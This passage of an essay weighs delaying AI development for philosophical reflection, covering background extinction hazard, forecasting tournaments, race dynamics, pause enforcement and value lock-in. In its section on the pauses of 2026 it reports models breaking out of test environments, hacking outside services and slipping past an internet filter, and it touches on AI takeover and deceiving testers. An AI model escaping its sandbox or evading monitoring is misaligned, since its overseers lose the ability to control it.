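A commenter in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites a model by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which a society spends more on safety as it becomes richer. Faster growth can therefore get the society through a dangerous period sooner and lower the total existential risk. This matters for a delay because some dangers grow the longer people are exposed to them.

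### Dangers that accumulate during the wait

A nuclear war could start in any year, so the longer governments delay AI, the more likely it is that one happens first. The danger from launching AI arises when people start using the system, and a delay may lower that danger but does not add to it. If a launch would have a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe whether it took place today or a century from now, launching today would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, had a combined 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, waiting a century would reduce that chance to 81 per cent, because humanity would have to survive the century as well as the launch.

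If the yearly hazard is h, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)ᵀ. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5 per cent, so a century's delay loses about 9.5 per cent of the expected future. With a hazard of 0.01 per cent, the loss is about 1 per cent.

| Length of delay | Lost at 0.1% a year | Lost at 0.01% a year | Lost to cosmic expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
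| 10 years | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.0000002% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.0000006% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.000002% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 9.5% | 0.00002% |

Over a century, then, even the lower hazard causes an expected loss about half a million times as large as the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Bostrom's delay of 10 million years would be justified only if humanity were already safe from other disasters. At a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, humanity would have effectively no chance of surviving that long, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a wait of only about a century.

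These losses also depend on a successful launch ending the background hazard. A superintelligence might do this by designing vaccines within days or helping governments avoid wars. If it only halved the hazard, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, the loss from a century's delay would be about 4.9 per cent instead of 9.5. If it didn't reduce the hazard at all, delay would cause no loss from this source, because the yearly danger would be the same with or without the delay.

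Anyone who expects humanity to have a vast future must believe that something will eventually reduce the hazard. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, which is far too short to settle distant galaxies. But something other than AI could reduce the hazard. If better vaccines and arms control made the world much safer during the first thirty years of a delay, the remaining seventy would add little risk.

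### How likely the other disasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the most detailed forecasts. In 2022 the institute recruited 169 people, some experts on particular risks and others superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people who best predicted what the other participants would say.

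Hadshar and the institute compare the superforecasters' median answers with the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
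|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The risk from natural disasters is the easiest of these to estimate because the record is long. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* notes that our species has survived for about 300,000 years and that a typical species lasts about a million. A lifespan of a million years implies an extinction risk of about 0.0001 per cent a year, or 0.01 per cent a century, which matches Ord's figure. If the natural risk had been ten times as high, humanity would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving this long.

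Nuclear war has a much shorter record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tournament's nuclear forecasts, participants disagreed even about how often it had happened. Some counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years. Others counted none, because neither bombing killed anything like 10 per cent of humanity, and used statistical rules for estimating the chance of something that has never occurred. Others gave more weight to close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis, although nobody knows how near those came to war.

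The experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 per cent, twice the superforecasters' figure. They differed more on extinction, which the experts put at 0.55 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.074 per cent. These figures imply that the experts thought about 7 per cent of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 2 per cent. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

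The widest gap in the table is for engineered pathogens, where Ord's figure is 330 times the superforecasters'. Ord's broader definition explains part of the difference, but can hardly account for all of it. The tournament's figure also came from a single survey question, which participants answered afterwards without the usual debate, because the institute's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens in detail might give someone dangerous ideas. Even so, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, because participants had expert advice and financial incentives and typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts.

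Subtracting the AI risk from each total gives only a rough yearly background hazard, because the experts on AI and the experts overall were different groups and medians do not subtract exactly.

| Forecast | All causes | AI | Everything else | Background hazard per year | Lost in a 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.6% | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| Tournament experts, to 2100 | 6% | 3% | 3% | 0.04% | 4% |
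| Ord, to 2120 | 16.7% | 10% | 7% | 0.07% | 7% |

A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year is therefore higher than any of these forecasts implies, and 0.01 per cent is close to the superforecasters' view. Ord's estimate remains influential; an Australian government minister cited it in a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May.

There is little evidence on which group to trust. Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions in 2025, the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well, and both had underestimated progress in AI.

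The experts may also be an unusual sample. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction. How the organisers asked the question may matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, than in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but the organisers did not test this in the tournament.

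### The hazard with AI frozen at today's level

All of these forecasts are for a world in which AI keeps improving. A delay would change that world, though existing systems would presumably stay in use, including any that can help people make weapons.

The best evidence concerns pandemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts also expected that safeguarding AI models and screening orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk almost back to 0.3 per cent. Fifty-nine per cent of the experts worked both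 on biosecurity and in biological laboratories, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result by a different method, a simple model based on historical attacks, expert opinion and comparable events. In this model, if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent.

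A freeze would prevent this rise if AI does not yet have the relevant capabilities. If it does, the freeze would leave the higher risk in place but give governments time to introduce DNA screening before AI made attacks even easier. A freeze should therefore make a pandemic less likely than if AI kept improving without better safeguards. But the risk would probably still be higher than with a safe superintelligence that could detect outbreaks and design vaccines.

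These epidemics are also far too small to threaten humanity's future. In the lone-attacker model, they cause an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or fewer than one person in 5,000. So a rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent in the chance of such an epidemic doesn't necessarily mean a fivefold rise in the chance of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that AI experts made in May and June 2026 for slow and rapid AI progress. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI causes the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

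With rapid progress, the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the experts attributed roughly 30 per cent of the total risk to AI. If the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 2 per cent in that case, the total is about 7 per cent, which again leaves about 5 per cent for other causes.

So these experts do not seem to expect rapid progress in AI to make the world much safer from other dangers. This weakens the case against delay, because the background hazard is a reason not to wait only if AI would reduce it. But the evidence is indirect. Nobody asked the experts what would happen after a successful launch, and some thought AI was so bound up with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. The slow scenario also allows more progress than a complete freeze would.

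The survey's figures also suggest that the background risk is low. If between 2 and 7 per cent of catastrophes end in extinction, as the forecasts for nuclear war imply, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 means a 0.1 to 0.35 per cent chance of extinction. That is at most 0.005 per cent a year, so a century's delay would lose at most half a per cent of the expected future. The loss would be higher if disasters that leave survivors often stop civilisation from ever recovering.

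### Barnett's objection

Bostrom's argument for safety assumes that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid impact that leaves the Earth lifeless but not for an AI takeover. AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity might settle the galaxies themselves, and their civilisation might contain as much well-being as a human one. Utilitarians are supposed to care about well-being regardless of species, so Barnett suspects that most people who use Bostrom's argument to justify delaying AI are relying on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species.

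Barnett allows that there could be a utilitarian case for delay. It might rest on evidence that AI systems will lack consciousness, or that AI with the wrong goals will cause immense suffering. But Barnett objects that advocates of delay seldom provide such evidence, and that many of them believe AI systems probably will be conscious.

How much the value of an AI civilisation matters depends on whether delay is losing galaxies or risking extinction. Suppose an AI civilisation would be 90 per cent as valuable as a human one, so that a takeover would lose only a tenth of the future's value. A delay that lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point then saves 0.1 per cent of that value, which is as much as would be lost in galaxies over 5 million years at Ord's rate. But a nuclear war that wiped out humanity before anyone had built advanced AI would leave no AI civilisation behind.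 To make up for a century of extinction risk at 0.01 per cent a year, the delay would have to lower the chance of a takeover by about ten percentage points, compared with one point if an AI civilisation would be worthless.

Some critics replied that Barnett had misplaced the burden of proof. They considered it a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, and saw little evidence for it. Barnett answered that there is equally little evidence that an AI civilisation would be less valuable, so neither assumption should be the default.

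Others argued that human generations share genes and culture, and therefore most of their values. AI systems would lack this shared background, so they would probably pursue things that humans consider worthless. Barnett pointed out that AI's values are far from random because developers train it on human writing, and that the present generation's values will die out anyway as later generations replace it. These arguments are only partly convincing. An AI trained on human writing can understand what people care about without caring about it too, and the comparison with later generations works only if AI would resemble humans about as closely as our grandchildren will.

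One critic thought it prudent to wait because the stakes are enormous and a launch may be irreversible. Barnett replied that AI might have better values than humans, in which case a delay could entrench worse ones. A delay is usually easier to reverse than a launch, but this advantage matters only if people learn more while they wait.

Barnett's objection is strongest against a delay whose only purpose is to keep humans in control. A philosophical delay would also give people time to study whether AI systems are conscious and what makes a life go well, and the value of an AI civilisation depends on the answers. The uncertainty Barnett recommends about these questions is a reason to study them before handing the galaxies to AI. Barnett prefers to focus on what people can estimate with some confidence, above all the benefits to those alive now, and favours speed on that basis.

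### If the future would be bad

Losing galaxies and centuries to delay matters only if people would have done something good with them. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living and calls this a weak, or undemanding, assumption. Most people think present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably give its members tolerable conditions. But it might not do so. If it ran trillions of digital minds as labour and wrongly believed that they could not suffer, a larger civilisation could cause more suffering.

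The long-run loss from delay depends on the average value of the futures that might follow. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and a bad one minus 100. If the good one has a 75 per cent chance, the average is 50, and the losses from cosmic expansion and background hazard are half what they would be if a good future were certain. If the two are equally likely, the average is zero, and waiting loses no expected long-run value. If the bad one is more likely, the average is negative, and each year of waiting prevents some expected harm, although people alive today would still lose the benefits of AI.

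If the average is negative, the extinction of humanity during the delay would count as an improvement, an implication few people would welcome. Someone who finds this absurd might conclude that the future is probably good, or that adding up well-being is the wrong way to judge it.

Many futures would probably fall between extremely good and comparatively worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* defends this view and concludes that people should try both to survive this century and to improve the values and institutions that might become locked in during it. If a typical surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of what the best one could, a century of delay at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would lose about 1 per cent of the best possible future in expectation, instead of 9.5 per cent.

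A delay might also change how good the long-run future is, which can be scored from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible future. If launching now would lead to a future worth 10 on average, and a century of philosophy would raise that to 20, waiting would be better even with a 40 per cent chance of extinction along the way, since 60 per cent of 20 is 12. If launching now would lead to a future worth 90, philosophy could add at most 10, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction would cancel that gain.

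## Which developers gain from a pause, and how one could be enforced

If every developer waits thirty years, what philosophers learn in that time can shape the first very powerful systems. But if only one developer waits, its rivals build those systems and choose their values. The developers most willing to wait for philosophy are presumably those who care most about it, so if only they wait, they leave the choice to people who care less.

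### A pause longer than the lead

Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses for four months, it still launches two months ahead, but if it pauses for a year, it launches six months behind. Dai's embryo selection plan would take 75 years, which is 150 times as long as the developer's lead.

Now suppose a launch by the careful developer would lead to a future worth 50 on average and a launch by the rival to one worth 30, where 100 is again the best possible. Four months of philosophy that raise the 50 to 51 are worthwhile. A year might have raised it to 53, but the rival launches first, so the future is worth 30 plus any gain from what the rival learns from the careful developer's published work. That gain would have to be more than 20 points to make up for losing the race. This assumes that the first launch permanently determines how good the future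 is.

Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause. Such a pause needs no regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. If the case for caution is very clear and strong, the competitor may agree to stop too. Safety researchers might make such a case by catching a system deceiving its testers. It is hard to think of a finding in metaethics that would persuade a competitor to stop.

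### When a rival is a reason to race

In 2022, few people who worried about AI were trying to slow it down, partly because they expected someone less careful to overtake them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questioned this reasoning with some simple games. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is also a chance, p, that everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. When p is 50 per cent, the average payoffs for one player are:

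| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Wait | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If both expect the other to wait, neither has a reason to build.

Other values of p give different games. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which beats waiting if p is below 45 per cent. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and waiting is worth −10, so building is better if p is below 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent, the players are in an ordinary arms race and should always build. Above 90 per cent, they should never build. Grace made up the payoffs and attaches no weight to the exact thresholds, but the games do show that having a rival is not always a reason to race.

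They also suggest that information alone could sometimes stop a race. Grace compares building a technology that would almost certainly kill its makers to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty. Information works less well against philosophical mistakes. A developer who is confident in its own values will think p is low even if those values would ruin the future, and will keep behaving as if it were in an arms race.

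Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which a developer does best by giving up the race. The rival puts all its effort into speed. If the developer puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 per cent to zero, but half of its safety work also protects the rival's system. The rival is somewhat more likely to lock in terrible values. The developer should still concentrate on safety, because a half-safe system built by the rival is better than an unsafe one built by either of them.

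The result depends on how much of a careful developer's work its rival uses. A company can adopt a technique that stops its AI from misbehaving without giving up any of its goals, but acting on a discovery in population ethics might require it to change them. The rival would therefore probably build much less than half of the careful developer's philosophical work into its own system.

### The race in late 2026

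According to Bostrom, it was unclear at the start of 2026 which developer was ahead, and any lead was only a few months. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American systems. The real gap may be larger, because the leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Donald Trump told reporters in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*).

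How quickly China would catch up during an American pause depends partly on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap with China had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

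If the official is right, American companies could pause with less risk of losing their lead. Their followers could copy the models already on sale, but would then have to make further progress themselves. If distillation contributes little to the followers' progress, they would keep advancing at nearly their present speed.

Faster progress also means that a developer gives up more by pausing for a month. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would give up as much progress in a three-month pause as it used to make in six months. If its rivals have sped up by the same amount, they would also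 close a six-month lead in three months. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it is not evidence that its rivals have sped up.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused in 2026 for safety reasons, for weeks at a time. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI cited the break-out and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

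During the two weeks, engineers strengthened the barriers around the training environments and extended the monitoring of models at work. The monitoring now uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until smaller experiments had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

The next interruption followed an incident on 20 September. According to a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), an AI agent with a search task found a gap in the filter on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human team received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, though customers could still use ChatGPT. It decided to abandon the affected training run and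 begin a new one with more safeguards.

Condon reported that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. While work was still suspended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for every stage from training to release, including isolated environments for research and close monitoring of models the company uses internally.

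Anthropic has also slowed down. It froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training after finding that its models had escaped from test environments in three cases, according to 北京商报. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will start training its next model in January instead of November, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help build later ones.

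These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals to agree. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that OpenAI described its September pause as a real competitive setback. But a company with a lead of a few months can easily absorb a two-week pause, though not one lasting decades. The companies could also tell when to restart, because engineers can check whether a filter works or an alarm goes off, whereas philosophers would have no comparable way to tell that a question had been resolved.

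### The jump after a pause

A common argument against pausing is that it would make later progress more sudden. While developers wait, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. Once the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once. If the computing power available for the largest training run grew fourfold each year, the first run after a three-year pause could be 64 times as large as the last one before it, and nobody would have experience with the models in between.

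Grace took a mild version of this argument seriously in 2022. Gradual progress makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, and people make better decisions if they have seen what slightly weaker systems can do. Like Bostrom, Grace also saw a case for saving a limited delay until a late stage, but thought these considerations could support either side.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose was more confident in a 2023 debate about pausing. Belrose expected a pause to lead to a dangerously fast jump and to stall safety research during it, because researchers would have no new models to study. Belrose saw the years before 2020 as a warning, arguing that safety researchers relied on theory then and that much of it turned out to be useless or misleading. Critics replied that nobody in the debate wanted to lift every restriction after a pause. They wanted a temporary halt to lead to lasting international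 rules on dangerous models. Others expected progress to return only partly, and gradually, to its earlier trend.

In 2026 Bostrom still lists the jump among the dangers of a pause. He adds an extreme case in which the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, when no government could control it.

A newer proposal might reduce the danger. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would rise as confidence in safety grew. If it rose slowly, developers could use the accumulated chips and algorithms gradually. But the limit would have to hold when developers were most tempted to break it, and 凤凰网 notes that Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce it.

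If AI development is delayed to settle philosophical questions, the size of the jump afterward depends on what else stops. Companies buy most advanced chips to train and run AI, so a long ban on larger models would reduce demand for chips and slow their accumulation. Progress in algorithms is harder to slow because researchers can test many ideas on small computers. Belrose's point about research matters less here, because philosophers can work on infinite value or population ethics without a more capable model to study.

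### What an agreement would have to verify

If all the leading developers paused together, none would lose its place. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from a slowdown if Anthropic's global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). Governments have not gone as far. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety, but Trump made his remark about brakes soon afterwards.

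A halt to the largest training runs would be the easiest thing to verify. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend these runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Hidden centres would be harder to find, although one participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that large numbers of chips use a great deal of electricity and give off heat. If companies could keep serving customers during the pause, inspectors would also have to check that they were not secretly using the same chips to train new models.

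A cap on capability is more difficult because the parties must agree on how to measure it. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A treaty that relied on such figures would depend on each company's honesty.

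Inspectors would have to watch more and more places over the decades. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed for a dangerous system every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years and a single chip after seventeen. Inspectors can keep track of a few enormous data centres but not every computer, so an agreement that lasted for generations would have to restrict research into algorithms too. In a passage that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky similarly argued that if only the leading developers hold back, they just delay when weaker ones can build the same thing, unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere.

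The agreement would also have to survive changes of government and wars. If it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 98 per cent chance of lasting two years but only a 47 per cent chance of lasting 75. At 5 per cent a year, those chances fall to 90 and 2 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 75 years, the yearly chance of collapse would have to be about 0.14 per cent. Ordinary treaties let members withdraw, and a country that withdrew from this one might gain a decisive advantage. Some authority would therefore need enough power to stop any country from leaving for as long as the delay lasted.

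Grace is more optimistic about restraint without a world authority. Countries with very different cultures have mostly stayed away from human cloning and from editing the genes of babies, although both might have economic value. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Grace also mentions that from the 1970s to the 2000s American regulators prohibited human trials of a vaccine against strep A, a bacterial infection that killed 500,000 people a year. Participants in the 2023 debate added the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

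These cases make a pause of several years seem more plausible, but they give weaker support for a pause of several decades. Industry had substitutes for CFCs, no country expected cloning to make it dominant, and the nuclear powers kept their own weapons while discouraging others from building them. A closer precedent would be an agreement among the strongest countries to give up a technology that each expected to bring it enormous wealth and military power, but nobody in the debate cited one.

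Belrose thought that a global pause could be worse if governments managed to enforce it than if they failed, and put the chance of tyranny under an enforced pause at roughly 30 to 40 per cent, compared with a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure of technical alignment. A critic objected that the risk of tyranny depends on the kind of pause, since a treaty with shared inspections is far less dangerous than a new world body with its own military. Belrose gave the treaty some chance of working but thought a global government would probably be necessary. The critic is more convincing about a pause of a year or two. Belrose's worry is harder to dismiss for a 75-year pause, which would have to restrict research as well as data centres, although neither side had much evidence for a numerical estimate.

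### Hanson's objection to a long reflection

Robin Hanson argues that a long reflection would be hard to enforce, even if people could use AI in the meantime and had to postpone only irreversible steps, because ordinary life is full of such steps. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be very hard to undo. For example, cars spread without anyone deciding on it for the whole world, and cities now depend on them. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would have to control much more than weapons and spacecraft, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

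Hanson also expects the reflection to change its participants. After living for generations in a static world devoted to discussing values, they might come to regard that world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong the reflection indefinitely, causing the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

One reply is that people may be well suited to a slow-changing society, since most of human history was extremely static compared with the period since the industrial revolution. That history shows that people can live in such a society, but technology changed slowly then without a world authority holding it back.

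Other critics accept that a long reflection would be rather dystopian but argue that the alternatives are worse, because AI might destroy humanity or competition might reshape minds until they no longer care about anything humans value. Hanson has described a future dominated by emulations, detailed computer simulations of human brains, and some critics attribute the disagreement to Hanson's willingness to accept such a world. Hanson answers that it would contain a great deal of value, probably more than today's world, and would be better than a reflection that never ended. Hanson also doubts that a century of reflection would produce rules that improved that world.

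A more effective reply is to propose a more limited pause. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. Postponing the settlement of other galaxies could be such a restriction, since it would not interfere with most people's lives. But people's values would keep changing in the meantime, and the reflection would not prevent irreversible changes on Earth.

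### How a badly run pause could do harm

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause and finds that those that can last longer also bring greater political dangers:

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One developer with a lead | A competitor catches up | Too little time if the race is close |
| One government | A political decision | Bureaucracy, and exemptions for the military |
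| Many governments by agreement | A joint decision, or cheating | Secret programmes, a permanent ban or a global police state |

Exempting national security from a pause would be a particular problem for anyone who wants AI to have better values, because civilian companies would stop while military projects continued, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Bostrom also thinks the military projects might do less competent work on alignment. A pause might push research to the least cooperative countries too. In both cases, the world would wait for its first very powerful system, and people with less interest in ethics would then build it.

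If a pause comes too early, people may also conclude that it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would do more good. If campaigners call for a pause that never happens and no disaster follows, the public may ignore their next warning. A badly designed law could keep researchers busy with paperwork without addressing the real dangers. But Bostrom notes that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research.

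Some of the dangers come from campaigning for a pause. By stressing how powerful AI will be, campaigners may persuade governments to compete harder for it. AI companies may unite in their own defence, play down the risks and sideline the researchers who worry about them. A pause could also lead the countries that agreed to it to accuse one another of cheating, and if it caused a recession, people might come to see the world as a fight over limited resources. Bostrom calls many of these outcomes quite plausible but does not estimate how likely they are, so they are not enough to show that a pause would do more harm than good. Because of these risks, though, the case for a pause has to include a plan for running it.

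A pause could also fail in the opposite way, by never ending. Grace found this fear hard to understand, since a delay seemed likely to end eventually by default. Bostrom compares the risk to a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water, puts off getting in for a minute, and then does the same again. A single dominant developer or an international body with control over the launch date could keep postponing the launch in this way, especially if its leaders were always healthy enough to expect several more decades of life. Competition would normally prevent this, but a pause strict enough to last for decades would remove the competition. A delay for philosophy would be especially likely to drag on, because on almost any launch date some philosophers would still disagree, and the leaders could cite that disagreement as a reason to wait.

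## Whether early decisions about AI would be permanent

Delaying AI to resolve philosophical questions makes sense only if something irreversible would otherwise happen before philosophers resolved them. If people could still correct an AI's moral mistakes fifty years after its launch, they could have its medicines now and improve its values later. Governments and moral codes have kept changing throughout history, so anyone who thinks AI could make values permanent has to explain why they would stop changing.

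### How values could become permanent

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) argues that past rulers lost control of the future because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI could remove all of these limits.

The essay draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about some feature of civilisation, so that the many ways it might turn out in the long run shrink to a much smaller set. Society can still change after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China could come to dominate the world, and one of them did, its government might still change many times, but the range of likely futures would be narrower.

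Suppose a dominant country, alliance or company wants to make its constitution permanent. As MacAskill retells their argument, it could do so in four steps:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AI the means. The AI might run the country itself, or every police and military robot might obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
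3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As later systems learn and change, it reloads the original AI to check that they still have the original goals.

Under this scheme, judges could in effect ask the drafters of the American constitution what they meant, whereas today they can only argue about it. Two rival countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI closely enough to know what it would enforce.

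Nobody can yet inspect an AI that closely, and the first step requires an AI that reliably does what its makers intend. People could therefore lock in their chosen values only after researchers had largely solved technical safety. However, an AI that had escaped control could use the same methods to preserve its own goals.

Death has also limited how long anyone's values stay in power, but digital minds do not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to closely imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Longer human lives would have a similar but milder effect, since the medicine that makes an early launch attractive would also keep today's leaders alive.

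Rulers might not need to suppress dissent. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could create citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. Views could also become fixed in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and are replaced by younger ones with better views. If moral progress works the same way, people who could choose their successors' moral views might end it without meaning to. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, might remove their own capacity to doubt.

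A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's shorter version of the essay, thought that redesigned minds would make society less stable. That seems right if everyone can freely use the technology to redesign minds, since people would change themselves in many different ways. The technology would produce stability mainly if one group controlled access to it, so the concentration of power is especially important.

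MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to concentrate power because a small lead in time could become a large lead in capability. A country six months ahead of its rival would be 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A group that dominated the world would no longer face the competition that has brought down earlier regimes. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become dictators are sadistic or psychopathic unusually often, and that a dictator never has to listen to opposing moral views.

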